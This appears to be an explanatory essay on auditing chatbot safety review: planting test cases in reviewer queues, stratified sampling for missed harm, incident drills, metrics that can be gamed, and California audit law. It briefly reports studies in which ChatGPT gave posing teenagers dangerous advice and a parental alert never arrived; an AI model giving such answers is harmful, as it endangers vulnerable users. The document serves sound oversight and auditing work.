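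- Assessors read the provider's documents on monitoring staff and look for staffing requirements.
- They compare the number of staff with the scale of the service.
- They look for records showing that monitoring led to safer or better output.
- They interview the staff to judge whether they understand their duties and can perform them.

The same part of the assessment covers the software that detects illegal input and the published rule for suspending users who keep entering it. A provider that fails on any of these points fails the whole part.

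None of the steps measures what share of harmful outputs the staff catch. A provider with a staffing plan, a plausible headcount, documented improvements and well-prepared interviewees could pass even if its reviewers missed nine in ten harmful conversations. The interview is probably the most informative step, but a reviewer could explain the procedure perfectly and still fail to recognise a harmful output, such as one that mentions a fatal dose.

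Elsewhere the appendix does ask for measurements. Assessors compare the provider's complaint records with the provider's own time limits. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the others. Another set of at least 2,000 questions tests the safety of the model's answers. An assessor who wanted to test the reviewers could put some of the harmful answers to those questions into the review queue.

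### Planting known cases in the queue

A seeded test measures how many planted cases reviewers catch. If they catch 80 of 100, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but chance affects the result, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. With 320 caught out of 400, the interval narrows to 76% to 84%. If a provider plants 100 cases a month, a fall from 80 caught to 75 is therefore weak evidence that its reviewers have got worse.

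The range is much wider for a single subject. If ten of the 100 cases concern medicines and reviewers catch five, their true catch rate for medicines could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. To find out whether they would recognise the heart-medicine error, the provider needs a separate test with many more medical cases.

Testing a team is much faster than testing a single reviewer. In the example with 10 million conversations a day, 91 reviewers work each day and each reads about 120 cases, ten of them harmful. Planting one harmful case per reviewer per shift gives 91 results a day and takes less than five hours of work in total. For a single reviewer, 100 results take 100 shifts, or about five months. Planting ten cases per shift would be quicker, but it would double the number of harmful cases in that person's queue. People miss a smaller share of harmful cases when harm is more common,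 so the test would probably overstate how much the reviewer normally catches.

Reviewers who recognise a test will read more carefully, so planted cases have to look like the rest of the queue. Real past conversations, with identifying details changed, work better than invented ones, which tend to make the harm too obvious. Each case needs a believable account history, a recent time stamp and a typical classifier score, because a reviewer who sees that the account was created that morning will guess that the case is a test. The cases should arrive at irregular times, and the same case shouldn't go to colleagues who might compare notes. Including some harmless cases makes the tests harder to spot and shows how often reviewers see harm where there is none. Somebody outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases.

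If the provider discards every case on which its experts disagreed about the right verdict, the test will be easier than the reviewers' actual work, so it makes sense to keep those cases and report their results separately.

The review tool must also stop a planted case from having real consequences. If a reviewer decides to call the police about an invented threat, the tool should record the decision but block the referral. Planted emergencies take up reviewers' time, so a provider should use few of them when the urgent queue is busy.

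A seeded test starts with a case already in the queue, so it doesn't test whether the classifier would have flagged it. Staff can test that too by messaging the chatbot from a test account as if they were users. Outsiders can do the same, but their results are harder to interpret. BrightCanary, which sells monitoring software to parents and so has a commercial interest, created an account for a fictional 13-year-old and spent several weeks sending ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide. Its *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* reports that no alert reached the parent. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* confirms that these alerts depend on both software and reviewers. Only OpenAI could find out whether the software missed the messages, a reviewer dismissed them, perhaps after correctly suspecting a test, or the alert failed to send.

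### Estimating the harm that nobody flagged

In the example, the classifier misses 100 harmful conversations a day among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or about 1 in 100,000. Suppose that reviewers look for them by reading $n$ unflagged conversations at random. Their chance of coming across at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

This reaches 95% when $n$ is about 300,000. Reading that many conversations at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or four weeks of work for the whole team, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the harmful conversation when they saw it. They also could not reliably estimate the number of harmful conversations from one case. To estimate it to within about 20%, they would have to find roughly 100, which means reading 10 million conversations.

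A better method is to read more of the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold and correct for the oversampling. Suppose the classifier flags every conversation that scores 0.60 or more. The provider could divide the rest into three score bands and read 10,000 conversations from each. The numbers of harmful conversations in this table are invented, and a real provider wouldn't know them.

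| Score | Unflagged conversations | Harmful ones among them | Found in 10,000, on average | Conversations each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 50,000 | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 940,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 94 |
| Below 0.10 | 9,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 900 |

Reviewers read one in five conversations from the top band, so each harmful one they find there counts as five. If they find 12, the estimate for that band is 60. A random sample of the same size, 30,000 conversations, would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a harmful one. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests this approach, called stratified sampling, by using it to estimate the recall of a keyword filter on a set of comments, and then of moderation on Reddit.

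The method is much weaker in the lower bands. Reviewers will usually find nothing there, so the estimated total will be about 60 instead of 100. Occasionally they will find one case, and the estimate will jump by 94 or 900. The estimate is right on average, but it takes many samples to become stable. The provider still has to read some conversations from every band, because a classifier that can't detect a subject may give very low scores to the worst cases. For example, the heart-medicine answer in the invented log scored only 0.11.

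A study of the social network Bluesky supports checking content both near the threshold and away from it. Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues could check them without the company's help in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). They judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six had labels that software mostly applies. Of the 21 harmful posts without labels, 17 were of kinds that Bluesky's staff mostly label, such as rudeness and threats. Reading random posts worked here because the researchers defined harm broadly enough to cover 2.7% of them.

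The researchers then searched 40 million posts for unlabelled ones that closely resembled 336 labelled images, and found 36 harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. To learn why, they ran the 36 posts through a reconstruction of Bluesky's image filter. Twenty-two scored somewhat below the threshold. The other 14 scored high only on features that no Bluesky rule used, so reviewing posts with scores near the existing thresholds wouldn't have found them. The proportions may differ for chatbot conversations, but chatbot services could easily copy the method of searching for close matches to known harmful cases.

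Pinterest has measured rare harm every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company gives every item some chance of being sampled, but a higher chance to items with many views and a high risk score. Staff correct for these unequal chances afterwards. An AI model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

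False positives are the main problem with using AI labels for rare harm. Suppose 0.1% of items are harmful, and the model catches 90% of those but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

$f$ is the model's false positive rate and $r$ is its recall. The formula gives the right answer, 0.1%, only if the provider knows $f$ very precisely. If $f$ were really 0.12% and the provider assumed 0.1%, the corrected rate would be more than a fifth too high.

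If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the model's false positives would outnumber the real cases by more than 100 to 1, and no correction could be precise enough. But people can read everything the model marks. Out of 300,000 unflagged conversations, it would mark about 300 harmless ones and two or three harmful ones. Reading these would take 15 hours, compared with 15,000 hours for all 300,000. The model has to be different from the classifier, and any harm that both miss still won't appear in the estimate.

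### A drill that starts at three in the morning

A drill tests whether people and controls work together. For example, a test user might report at three in the morning that the chatbot has recommended a double dose of a medicine. The medicine is invented, so staff can actually block the topic without affecting patients. The timer runs from when the report arrives until test questions get the blocked response in every region and through the app, the website and the programming interface. Somebody should ask those questions, because a "blocked" status on a screen may show only that a person ordered the block.

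It makes sense to announce the first drill so that staff can find wrong phone numbers, missing permissions and broken switches without anyone mistaking the exercise for a real emergency. Later drills should be unannounced, to test whether anyone responds. If staff take 20 minutes to apply the block when they expect the drill and 95 minutes when they don't, the control probably works and the delay comes from noticing the report or reaching someone with authority. A director and one engineer should know about the drill in advance and have an agreed phrase to end it if a real incident occurs.

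Some drills should disable the main control to measure how long a manual stop takes when the automatic one fails, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. Providers can rehearse rollbacks and full shutdowns on a copy of the service or a small share of its traffic.

The provider should also test different kinds of incidents. China's guide on responding to generative AI incidents lists ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). To test the response to a user in danger, staff could link a test account for a teenager to one for a parent and measure how long the alert takes to appear on the parent's phone.

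Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. A system that fails about one time in five could still pass twelve monthly drills in a row.

### Which measures to publish

| Measure | Details to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer catch rate | Number of planted cases, range of uncertainty, results by type of harm |
| Missed harm | Estimate, range of uncertainty, how the provider chose the sample |
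| False alarms by reviewers | Results for planted harmless cases, successful appeals |
| Response time | Median, slowest 5% and slowest single case, by hour of arrival |
| Unfinished cases | Number still open at the end of the month, age of the oldest |
| Drills | Every result, including failures, and whether staff knew in advance |

A median labeling time can be short even when some labels take much longer. In an extreme example, Singh and colleagues found that half of the self-harm labels on Bluesky appeared within about 10 seconds of the post, but the slowest 5% took more than ten days. Software applies most of these labels, and Bluesky reported that people apply 8% of them. The labels applied by people may account for many of the long delays.

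Response times usually cover only closed cases. A report that has waited three weeks doesn't affect the median until a reviewer closes it, so the provider should also publish how many cases are still open.

Publishing detailed results could help people who want to misuse the service. If a provider announced that its reviewers catch only 40% of threats in one language, some of them might switch to that language. The provider could give the detailed figures to regulators and auditors, and publish broader ones.

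### How the numbers can mislead

A reviewer with a five-minute target can meet it by dismissing every case that would take longer. Managers can also move late cases to a less urgent queue, or stop timing a case when the user gets an automatic reply. To discourage this, the provider can have a second person reopen a random sample of dismissed cases and measure speed and accuracy on the same planted cases.

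Override rates, which measure how often reviewers disagree with the software, prove little about whether review works. In the example, about 92% of flags are false, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss about 92% of them. A reviewer who dismissed 92% at random would have the same override rate but would confirm only about 74 of the 900 harmful conversations, along with 826 harmless ones. A low override rate could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers accept whatever it flags.

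A provider can improve several measures at once by raising the classifier's threshold. In the example, moving from the middle threshold to the high one shortens the queue and waiting times and raises precision. But it triples the number of harmful conversations the classifier misses, and outsiders would learn of this increase only if the provider also published an estimate of missed harm.

A provider can also manipulate a seeded test by planting easy cases, warning its staff, or deciding afterwards that the cases they missed were debatable. This is harder if an outsider chooses the cases and records the right verdicts before the test.

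### What outside auditors may see

California's SB 1119 requires independent audits of companion chatbots that admit children. According to the text on GovBuddy, the auditor gets access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. The operator must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years.

The law doesn't expressly let auditors interview reviewers or plant test cases. The auditors' report must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, so they could ask for the results of planted tests and drills, if the operator has run any. The operator may also restrict note-taking and copying and make auditors read the material on its premises. Without a copy of the response times, an auditor would find it hard to check the figure for the slowest 5%.

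The operator has to post only a high-level public summary of the results on its website, within 90 days of receiving the report. It sends a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can request the report itself "for cause". The operator may redact trade secrets and private information from the attorney general's copy of the report, which remains confidential.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules. The second applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law in September 2026, so the second version will probably apply. The second version leaves out several detailed safeguards in the first, including a ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result and a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

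AB 1405's independence rules apply to auditors on a new state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, which is also the deadline for the first audits of chatbots already on the market. Many of those audits will presumably take place in 2028, when there may be no registered auditors. SB 1119 would still require an independent auditor, but gives little detail on what independence means.

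For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on their own tests. Researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers judged more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Such tests can't show whether anyone at the company noticed the responses.

Outsiders also can't repeat the Bluesky study on a chatbot, because only the user and the provider can see a conversation. Belli (2026) notes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that an outside audit might therefore need users to donate their chats. People who donate may not be typical users, and their chats don't include the provider's classifier scores or reviewers' verdicts. Companies can voluntarily give researchers more access, but they can also withdraw it, as Meta did when it closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

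An audit is also more useful if the provider can repeat it after fixing a fault. Park and colleagues interviewed four industry practitioners, who wanted to know which risks an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce the successful attacks. To make an audit of a review team repeatable, the auditor would need to record each planted case, what the reviewer's screen showed and the time of every step.

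Belli prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take their own samples. A regulator could apply this approach to chatbots by planting its own cases in a provider's review queue and sending its own test reports at night. The regulator would need legal authority and experts who can agree on the right verdicts.
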